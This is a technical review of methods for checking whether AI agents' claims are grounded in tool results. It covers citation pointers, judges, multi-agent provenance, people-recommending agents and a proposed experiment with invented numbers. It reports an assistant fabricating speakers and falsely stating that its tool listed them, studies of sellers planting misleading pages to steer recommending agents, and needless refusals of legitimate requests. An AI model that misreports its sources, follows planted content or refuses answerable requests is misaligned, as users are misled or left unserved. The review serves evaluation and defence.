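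- **Quotation:** the sentence repeats the evidence. Text recognition returns "Yamaha", and the sentence states that the visible text reads "Yamaha".
- **Compression:** the sentence shortens the evidence without adding anything.
- **Inference:** the sentence combines or calculates from evidence, for example by identifying the motorcycle's maker from the image and finding in a search result when that maker first raced.

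In the last stage of training, the model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and every pointer passed. It earned a bonus for citing more of the tool calls it had made, which discouraged useless calls. The table gives results on 2,550 test questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers whose pointers all passed | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use only | 70.9% | No pointers | 4,949 |
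| Tool use with pointers | 73.6% | 77.5% | 4,034 |
| Pointers, then rewards | 78.2% | 93.6% | 3,486 |

The rewarded model also had more training, which could explain part of its gain. But when the researchers removed either the pointer requirement or the citation bonus from the rewards, accuracy reached only about 75%, so both seem to have helped.

The 93.6% figure is less certain than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the pointers passed, even though a program could check exactly whether a tool call exists and contains the quoted words. The researchers had also discarded about 40% of the original examples, including those where removing the cited evidence left the answer unchanged, so the remaining questions were probably easier to trace. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid pointer also doesn't prove that the model used the evidence. The model could have answered from memory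 and found a suitable quotation afterwards.

### Judging whether the evidence implies the claim

Research agents, which search the web and write cited reports, often cite real pages that don't support their claims. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), these agents also invent 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cite, an error that a simple lookup can catch. The paper also reports an earlier benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes a subtler error, in which a chemistry agent attributed reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

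Some of these errors happen because the model has read too little of the source. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), showing a small model more text from each source raised the share of citations that supported their claims from 45% to 58%.

Hu and colleagues compared four ways of checking support, using types of error that had played no part in tuning them.

| Method | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
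|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 34.9% | 14.1% |
| Rules for numbers, names, dates and contradictions | 9.4% | 16.1% |
| Model trained to judge whether one text implies another | 15.6% | 15.1% |
| General language model as judge | 12.5% | 14.1% |

The rules were best at stopping unsupported claims, but every method rejected about one supported claim in seven. One rule requires every number in the claim to appear in the quoted passage, so it would reject a correct total that the agent calculated from two other numbers. Software should check such a total by repeating the calculation.

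*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that grades whether an agent has done its task. One model investigates the agent's work and proposes claims about it, citing a location in the records for each. A program compares exact values, and a separate model judges interpretive claims. The second model sees only the claim and the cited text, which keeps the first model's reasoning from influencing its judgment.

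The researchers tested Sauron on 637 pairs of agent runs, one with an inserted fault and one without. It caught 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs. A simpler judge with the complete record of each run caught 84% and wrongly flagged 13%, so having all the evidence isn't enough to judge it well. Claim checking accounts for only part of Sauron's advantage. Removing claim checking lowered F1, a score that combines missed faults and false alarms, from 0.96 to 0.93 on a separate set of 860 grading criteria, and the loss came entirely from the interpretive claims.

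None of these checks can reveal what a tool left out. If the archive tool searched only the first million characters of a transcript for a word and found nothing, a claim that the word is absent would still match a receipt showing zero results. Jeffries likewise found that incomplete tool text led verifiers to accept false answers. A developer can at least require every claim of absence or completeness to cite the line stating what the tool searched. Conversely, a judge that doesn't see the tool result may reject a correct fact taken from it.

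### Costs in time, tokens and rejected answers

The exact checks add little overhead. Basu's checks added about 12 milliseconds per answer, although fetching cited pages again takes 200 to 500 milliseconds. Writing and checking a receipt took Hu and colleagues' system less than a millisecond, and in a small controlled test, each receipt added three tokens and one check. Rerunning the whole agent to confirm that it would behave the same way took 16.9 seconds.

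In tests with complete agents, issuing a receipt for the final answer increased the average time per task from 19.4 to 20.2 seconds and hardly changed the success rate, which went from 71.4% to 71.1%. Agents that stopped searching once they had found supporting evidence averaged 15.7 seconds.

Model-based checks cost more. Sauron took 30 seconds and cost $0.21 per run in the test with inserted faults. In the separate test, removing claim checking cut its cost by 40%.

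A system that depends on the model to label its claims will also reject some correct answers because their labels are missing. In Basu's experiments, Claude supplied the labels about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%, and the system treated every unlabelled answer as ungrounded. Of the claims it marked as ungrounded, 71.2% were correct. For low-risk questions, showing such claims with a warning may be better than deleting them.

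### Passing claims between agents

In a chain of agents, a later agent often reads only the previous agent's text, not the tool result behind it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how doubts disappear when one agent hands its work to another, so a later verifier sees only a polished answer.

In their November study, *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) measured how claims change along such a chain. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted and passed each through five agents. Each agent wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next, but none received new evidence. In one version, the agents passed on only text. In the other, they also passed on the claim's support status, source, evidence and history as structured data.

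| After five agents | Text only | With provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout: claims with the same meaning | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Same model throughout: unsupported share of the text | 31.1% | 2.1% |
| Five different models: claims with the same meaning | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Five different models: unsupported share of the text | 59.0% | 2.9% |

The difference is large, but the provenance may not explain all of it. The structured format also had a separate field for the claim, which may have encouraged the agents to copy it instead of rewriting it. Passing an unsupported claim along unchanged also doesn't make it any better supported. All five models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

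Cao and Dou also tested whether the provenance itself survived each hand-off. An agent's output passed only if it met five conditions:

1. It was valid JSON and contained the text of a claim.
2. The support status matched the one the agent had received.
3. The source was the same.
4. The evidence was the same.
5. The history and the number of hand-offs were correct for that stage.

When all five agents used the same model, 84 to 94% of outputs passed, depending on the stage. In the mixed chain, the pass rates by stage were 100%, 100%, 99.7%, 64.6% and 99.9%. Mistral ran fourth and had the 64.6% rate, but the models always ran in the same order, so the cause could be the model or its position.

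The test compares each agent's output with what that agent received, so the fifth agent can pass after the fourth has failed. The 99.9% pass rate at the last stage therefore doesn't show that provenance survived the whole chain. The share of chains that passed at every stage is between 64.2%, the share if no chain failed twice, and 64.6%, the lowest rate at any stage. By the same reasoning, between 52% and 84% of the same-model chains passed at every stage.

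It would be safer for agents to pass on only the identifier of the stored result than to copy the provenance. Software could use the identifier to retrieve the source and evidence, so the final check would use the original tool result however many agents had rewritten the claim.

### Asking a model whether a source is current

Software that checks a cited document's date can't show that a newer document has replaced it, so a developer might ask a model to judge this. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested four models as judges in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, using RFCs, the documents that define many internet standards. In 48 cases, an answer cited an RFC that another had replaced. The judges saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, but no sentence that mentioned the replacement.

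In some versions, the judges also saw a line from an amendment record, a list of which documents have replaced which. With a correct record, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the outdated citations, but a simple lookup with no model would have caught as many. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the outdated documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

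| Judge | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record: "in force", with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The judges mostly relied on the record rather than the documents they were given. With the record, Gemini missed 22 errors that it had caught without it, and it raised no objection in any of those answers. The wording "no replacement recorded" helped little, even though it is true and "in force" is not.

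The warning restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 answers that cited an RFC that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of these with the plain record, but 8 with either the warning or the documents alone.

Without a record, the judges seem to infer replacement partly from how similar two documents look. Every updated RFC that they wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer one. They rarely objected to an old RFC when the question concerned a time before its replacement, so they took the date of the question into account.

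Shah and colleagues' counts suggest that combining a lookup in the record with a judge that sees only the documents would catch more outdated citations than showing the judge the record, though they did not test the combination. A lookup in the damaged record would catch 24 of the 48 outdated citations, and Gemini, reading only the documents, caught 23 of the other 24. Together they would catch 47, compared with 25 when Gemini saw both the documents and the damaged record. For GPT-5.5, the figures are 47 and 33. The combination would also raise more false alarms, since from the documents alone Gemini wrongly flagged 6 of the 48 updated RFCs and GPT-5.5 flagged 8. When the lookup and the judge disagree, the software should therefore check the publisher's site before rejecting the answer.

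## Evaluating agents that recommend people or actions

A developer at Sentry, a software-monitoring company, built an assistant to help people plan a conference visit and asked it "Who are some famous speakers?" The part of the assistant that received the question had one data tool, `getTracks`, which returns the name, colour and description of each session track but no speakers. The assistant answered that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage. It also named "Chris Hagen, Founder of Stability AI", who does not exist. When the developer asked where it got Altman's name, the assistant replied that `getTracks` lists the speakers for each session.

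A program can catch this error without a language model. It extracts every personal name from the answer and rejects the answer if any name appears in neither the tool result nor the conference's table of speakers. The developer added such a test, tightened the prompt and changed which questions go to which tools. The test still accepts a real speaker whom the tool never returned, because the name is in the table. That answer would be true but unsupported, so a stricter test would check names against the tool result alone.

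Matching recommended names against a catalogue is also inexact. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested models that recommended products, businesses and films without access to a catalogue. About 51% of the recommendations for Amazon, 11% for Yelp and 1% for the film site MovieLens were not in the catalogue. But a language model did the checking, and it was wrong about 22% of the time for Amazon and 2% for MovieLens, mostly on numbered or sized versions of a product. People's names are also hard to match when two people share a name or one name has several spellings.

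Even a perfect check that recommended people exist can't detect a bad match. For example, if an attendee wants to learn about databases, the assistant could recommend a real speaker whose talk is about robot vision and still pass the check.

### What a recommendation claims

In the people-finding result described earlier, 63 employees matched a search for battery recycling and the tool showed five. An agent that answers "Ask Dana Birch" makes several claims at once:

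| Part of the recommendation | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The directory lists Birch as Head of Recycling | Compare the claim with the tool result |
| Judgement of fit | A department head is the right person for this question | Ask someone who knows what the user needs |
| Silence about the others | None of the 58 people not shown would be better | Read the other 58 profiles |

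The claim checks in the previous section cover only the facts, but whether a recommendation fits depends on needs that the user may not have stated. Ivo Bartos, the chemist, might be a better choice than Birch for a question about battery chemistry. The claim about the other 58 people is the hardest to catch because the agent never writes it down, so a verifier that checks the answer sentence by sentence will miss it.

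Many recommendations, unlike most questions, have no answer key. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing*, contrast a request for the co-chairs of a particular conference with a request for machine-learning engineers who are moving into biotech research. Nobody can list everyone who fits the second request. Users also leave out requirements. In a test with 40 requests, the researchers hid half of each request's requirements. A model that read the shortened request once recovered 14% of the hidden requirements, while one that could ask a simulated user a few questions recovered 68%. Some bad matches therefore come from requirements that were missing before the agent called any tool.

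### Benchmarks for finding people

He et al. compared 21 systems on 691 requests with no fixed answer. They pooled every relevant person that any system found, 93,444 in total, and measured each system's share of the pool. Their own product, DINQ TalentScout, found 24.1%, and the next-best system found 12.6%.

This measure rewards long lists. TalentScout returned about 50 people per request, of whom about 33 counted as relevant. A language model judged relevance from each person's name, organisation and title. The model could also mark someone as probably invented, but the scoring removed only people marked as off-topic, so someone marked as probably invented could still count as a "relevant real person".

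Of 30 professional recruiters, 25 ranked TalentScout first. GLM-5.2 came third even though it had found only 6 to 7% of the pool. He et al. attribute its ranking to its short, focused lists. The recruiters saw only the people on each list, so they couldn't judge whom a system had missed.

TalentScout's own records also omit the reasons for doubting a match. Each candidate comes with links, a confidence score and a text explaining the match, but the text covers only the requirements that the person meets. Doubts appear only as a lower score, so a recruiter who sees a confidence of 0.5 can't tell whether the person lives in the wrong city or the system failed to confirm their employer.

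*PeopleSearchBench* (2026) breaks each of its 119 requests into separate criteria. For "senior ML engineers at Google in Bay Area", these are the role, the current employer and the location. For every person returned, a model searches the web and marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). Unlike a single overall mark, these marks show which requirement failed. They also agreed well with those of human annotators. However, a person gets 0 both when the evidence contradicts a criterion and when there is no evidence, so someone with little online presence can look like a bad match.

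The benchmark averages the criteria to give each person a relevance between 0 and 1, then scores the first ten places:

score = 100 × Σ [relevanceᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / Σ [1 / log₂(i + 1)], for i = 1 to 10

An empty place counts as zero, so an agent that returns three perfect candidates and stops scores 47, while one that returns ten people who each meet half the criteria scores 50. The gap is wider on the benchmark's coverage measure, which counts anyone who meets at least half the criteria as qualified. On that measure, the first agent scores 30 for this request and the second scores 100. An agent tuned to these scores would learn to add weak candidates.

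Lessie, whose developers helped write the paper, received the highest overall score, 65 out of 100. The paper also dates its tests to January 2025, before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models it tested. This error is serious because the study checks where people currently work.

Some studies check separately whether a recommended person exists and whether that person meets the request's criteria. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, had 22 models recommend physicists and compared the names with the American Physical Society's publication records. The models were better at naming real physicists than at naming ones from the requested field, decade or career stage. Giving two Gemini models web search barely changed their already high share of real names, and they produced a usable list less often on most tasks.

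Past choices are also an imperfect standard for scoring recommendations. *OmniReview* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 202,756 records of academic peer review to test systems that recommend reviewers. One task is to avoid unsuitable reviewers, and another is to find qualified people no editor had assigned. Without the second task, a benchmark would count everyone editors had overlooked as a wrong answer.

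Two studies come closer to the controlled experiments described earlier. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) edits the evidence for individual qualifications in résumés, for example by removing a mention of SQL, and has four models evaluate 210 résumés 20 times each. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) tests whether changing signs of authority changes which paper a model recommends. However, the first study doesn't vary where or when the qualifications were recorded, and the second covers recommendations of papers rather than people or actions.

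None of these studies varies the source and date fields in the tool results of an agent that recommends people, so they can't show whether such fields would improve its recommendations. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) lists timestamps, archived evidence and measures of freshness among the things that benchmarks for recruiting agents still need.

### Recommending what to do

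A bad recommendation can do harm as soon as someone acts on it. *Diviner* (2026), which describes an agent that looks for the causes of faults in large computer systems, points out that the agent's two ways of failing have different consequences. If it reaches no conclusion, the engineer keeps investigating, but plausible, unsupported advice may lead the engineer to follow a false lead while the fault continues.

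Agents that recommend people or actions are hard to grade after an incident because the final report often includes facts that engineers discovered later, and the original logs may no longer exist. A grader who relies on the report might mark down a sensible recommendation or reward a lucky guess. *Diviner* recommends reconstructing the information that was available during the incident. If someone will act on the advice hours later, the test should also include evidence that expires before then.

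Benchmarks for responding to computer break-ins separate the diagnosis from the advice. *SecRespond* (2026) gives one score for identifying the problem with cited evidence and another for the repair plan, which gets zero if it includes a step that could destroy data. *APTInvestBench* (2026) covers only the investigation. Its search tool returns at most 32 KiB at a time. The agent may list an intruder's action only if the records directly support it. Plausible but unproved explanations go in a separate field, as do gaps in the evidence. The agent may leave the list of actions empty if it explains the gaps. An agent that recommends people could use the same format, so that a guess about someone's suitability doesn't look like a fact from a directory.

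Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *NEIGHBOR*, found another problem with grading against a reference answer. NEIGHBOR is a public-service agent that advises residents of a city district on matters such as repairs and service charges, using official documents and the resident's own records. They compared seven systems, four of which had tools, on 50 questions. A human expert and a model judge each scored all 350 answers.

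The judge's instructions were to treat a specific amount, address or contact as fabricated if it was neither in the reference answer nor implied by the question. Answers that used tools often included such details. On the 10-point scale for avoiding fabrication, the judge scored tool-using systems 2.29 points lower than the expert did, and models without tools 0.68 points lower. In one case, the reference answer deferred to a separate policy document for the fee rates. All three versions of NEIGHBOR gave the same rates, and the expert scored each answer 8, while the judge scored them 2 or 3.

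The expert scored the full version of NEIGHBOR, which has both documents and resident records, higher than the version with only documents (7.74 to 7.16), but the judge scored the documents-only version higher (6.04 to 5.80).

However, the expert's scores don't prove that the fee rates were correct. Neither grader received the tool results, and the expert's instructions allowed extra details as long as they didn't contradict the reference answer, so an invented rate could have passed. A grader needs the stored tool result to distinguish a fact the agent looked up from one it made up.

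### Checking the evidence before ranking

A recommending agent often reads text written by people who want to be recommended. Sellers can rewrite their web pages to appear more prominently in AI systems' answers, a practice called generative engine optimization. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this practice using 600 shopping requests for products such as headphones and baby monitors.

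For each request, a model received a shortlist of products and their sources. The researchers rewrote one seller's page at a time to promote a product that was not the best match. The other sources stayed truthful and could contradict the seller. The table shows how often the promoted product reached the model's top three.

| Model | Truthful seller page | Misleading page | Misleading page; model must give reasons and citations | Misleading page; model must check evidence first |
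|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 64.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 85.8% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 73.2% |

Requiring reasons and citations made the problem slightly worse for two of the models. It helped Gemma avoid the promoted product, but the overall quality of its rankings fell from 69 to 40 out of 100. A model can easily cite a misleading page, and the kinds of rewriting that attracted the most citations to misleading lines also promoted the product most effectively.

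The evidence check helped all three models. Before ranking products, the model had to list the evidence for and against each important claim. For example, if a seller's page stated that the cheapest plan included a certain login feature but the pricing page contradicted this, the model had to record the contradiction. The benefit may come from listing the evidence before choosing a product or from having to look for contrary evidence, since the request for reasons and citations required neither.

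An agent can get the facts right and still make a bad recommendation. In an analysis of Gemma's responses to misleading pages, 58.6% of the responses that recognised the promoted product's main flaw still ranked it in the top three. A verifier that checked only the facts might find no error in those responses. The model also did the evidence check itself, with no software to confirm it, and promoted products remained far more common than with truthful pages.

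Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedGEO*, instead compare each product claim with a separate collection of evidence, which includes listing records, buyers' reviews and certification registers. They distinguish these kinds of support:

- **Independent support:** a source separate from the seller confirms the claim, such as a register that lists the product's safety certificate.
- **Documented support:** a listing record documents the claim as a fact, but no independent source confirms it.
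- **Self-claimed only:** the evidence contains the claim only as the seller's own assertion.
- **Unsupported:** nothing in the collection supports the claim, though it may still be true.

A further label, unverifiable, covers claims that the evidence cannot settle. The system then lowers a product's score for unsupported claims that are relevant to the search:

new score = old score − λ × (unsupported claims / largest number of relevant claims for any candidate)

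The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. In an invented example with λ = 40, a product has a score of 80 and five relevant claims, three of them unsupported. If no other candidate has more than five relevant claims, the product's new score is 80 − 40 × 3/5 = 56.

Xia and colleagues tested this on 50 product searches. With λ = 40, products with unsupported details appeared in the top three 43% of the time instead of 65%, while products with equally detailed but supported descriptions stayed at 75%. Adding evidence for the unsupported details, without changing the product text, brought those products back to 65%, so the ranking depended on the evidence and not on the style of the description.

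The method depends heavily on complete evidence. When the researchers removed the records behind honest claims, honest products lost places too, and the rate of wrongful demotions rose by 30.7 percentage points. The main results also used labels based on how the researchers had built the descriptions. None of the three models they tried as automatic judges met the reliability standard they had set in advance.

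The formula also treats independent and self-claimed support alike, since only unsupported claims lower the score. Xia and colleagues chose this to avoid penalising sellers for describing their products honestly. The same choice arises in people search when employees list their own skills. Rewarding only independently confirmed skills would favour people with well-documented careers over equally able colleagues. It would be fairer to leave the ranking unchanged and tell the user who supplied each fact, which the complete staff-search result already includes.

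### A test of source, date and limit statements

A factorial experiment, which switches several factors on and off in every combination, could test how source and date fields affect an agent's recommendations of people. It would extend the paired wordings in Jeffries's experiment from one factor to several. The procedure below uses the staff directory from earlier, and all its numbers are invented.

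1. **Freeze the data.** Copy the directory and fix the current date, so that every search returns the same people, including searches for further pages.
2. **Write 250 requests.** At least one suitable person exists for 200 of them and nobody suits the other 50. Some of the searches should be complete and up to date, so that the agent has no reason for caution.
3. **Make the answer key.** Before any agent runs, two people who know the company read the full directory and list everyone suitable for each request.
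4. **Prepare eight versions of the tool text.** They cover every combination of source, date and limit statements, each either present or absent. The people and their order stay the same.
5. **Add an instruction-only arm.** This ninth version has no added statements, but the system prompt tells the agent to state only what the tool result establishes and to recommend nobody if the evidence is insufficient.
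6. **Run and grade.** The agent answers every request with every version, and the graders don't know which version it saw.

Freezing the whole directory instead of one result lets the agent fetch another page, which may be the main benefit of telling it that 58 people are missing from the result. The graders should receive the frozen records so they don't repeat the mistake of NEIGHBOR's judge. They should also use the same complete evidence for every version, because incomplete tool text misled the verifiers in Jeffries's experiment.

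They would score four things:

- **Unsupported claims:** the share of answers with at least one claim that the complete evidence does not establish.
- **Wrong recommendations:** the share of answers that name someone who is not in the answer key.
- **Needless refusals:** the share of the 200 answerable requests for which the agent recommends nobody.
- **Cost:** the average number of tokens per answer, including further searches.

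The results might look like this (invented numbers):

| Statements in the tool result | Unsupported claims | Wrong recommendations | Needless refusals | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 4% | 2,000 |
| Source | 52% | 26% | 5% | 2,100 |
| Date | 54% | 28% | 5% | 2,100 |
| Limit | 40% | 22% | 6% | 2,600 |
| Source and date | 46% | 24% | 6% | 2,200 |
| Source and limit | 32% | 18% | 7% | 2,700 |
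| Date and limit | 34% | 20% | 7% | 2,700 |
| Source, date and limit | 20% | 14% | 8% | 2,800 |
| None, with the instruction | 38% | 26% | 22% | 1,900 |

To find the average effect of the limit statement on unsupported claims, subtract the mean of the four versions without it from the mean of the four versions with it:

(40 + 32 + 34 + 20)/4 − (60 + 52 + 54 + 46)/4 = 31.5 − 53 = −21.5 percentage points

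The same calculation gives −9.5 points for the source and −7.5 for the date. Each estimate uses all 2,000 runs of the first eight versions, so one experiment can replace three separate ones.

The table can also show whether the statements lower the rate more together than their separate effects would suggest. In the invented results, the source, date and limit statements lower it by 8, 6 and 20 points when used alone. If these effects added up, using all three would lower the rate from 60% to 26%. With all three, it falls to 20%, slightly lower than that sum predicts.

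The instruction-only arm shows why the other measures matter. The instruction leads to slightly fewer unsupported claims than the limit statement (38% versus 40%), but it also makes the agent needlessly refuse 22% of answerable requests, compared with 6% for the limit statement. A tenth version with all three statements and the instruction would show whether the instruction improves results once the agent has the facts.

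Oh and colleagues found that even a date field containing "unknown" lowered accuracy, so it would be worth adding a version with an irrelevant line of similar length. The analysis should compare versions request by request, because nine answers to one request are not independent. Repeating some runs would show how much the answers vary by chance.

The same design works for recommended actions. The frozen data could be server logs, and the limit statement could be "search timed out; nothing after 09:20 was read". Graders should count dangerous recommendations separately, as *SecRespond* does, because an average over many harmless answers can obscure one that would delete a customer's data.

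### When a low error rate reflects silence

An agent can make fewer unsupported claims simply by answering fewer requests. In another invented example, two agents receive the same 100 requests, and a suitable person exists for each one:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 100 | 20 |
| Factual claims made | 500 | 100 |
| Unsupported claims | 50 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
| Good recommendations | 70 | 18 |
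| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 2 |
| Needless refusals | 0 | 80 |

Agent B's unsupported-claim rate is five times lower, but it helps only 18 users instead of 70.

Real systems show similar trade-offs. In the study of physicists, proprietary models named a higher share of real people than open-weight models but produced usable lists less often, and Espín-Noboa and Méndez calculated accuracy only from the usable lists. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested whether 13 models would recommend products promoted by planted web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended them, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4% of cases. But in a smaller test about software add-ons for agents, Claude rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate system, in 8 of 10 cases with no planted pages, an error that a test using only planted pages would have missed.

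An agent can also recommend someone without giving reasons. "Ask Dana Birch" contains no explicit claim, so a program that counts unsupported statements would give it a perfect score. Adding obvious facts, such as the name of Birch's office, would also lower the percentage of unsupported claims by increasing the total number of claims. To prevent both problems, graders can treat every recommendation as including the claim that the person meets the request, and report the number of unsupported claims per request as well as the percentage.

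Which agent is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a needless refusal counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong recommendation counts as w, Agent A's errors total 30w and Agent B's total 2w + 80. The totals are equal when w is about 2.9, and Agent B is better when w is higher. Agent A is the better choice for suggesting a colleague to email, where a wrong name wastes a few minutes. If the agent is choosing who should shut down a chemical plant, a wrong recommendation could easily do far more harm than three needless refusals, so Agent B would be the better choice.
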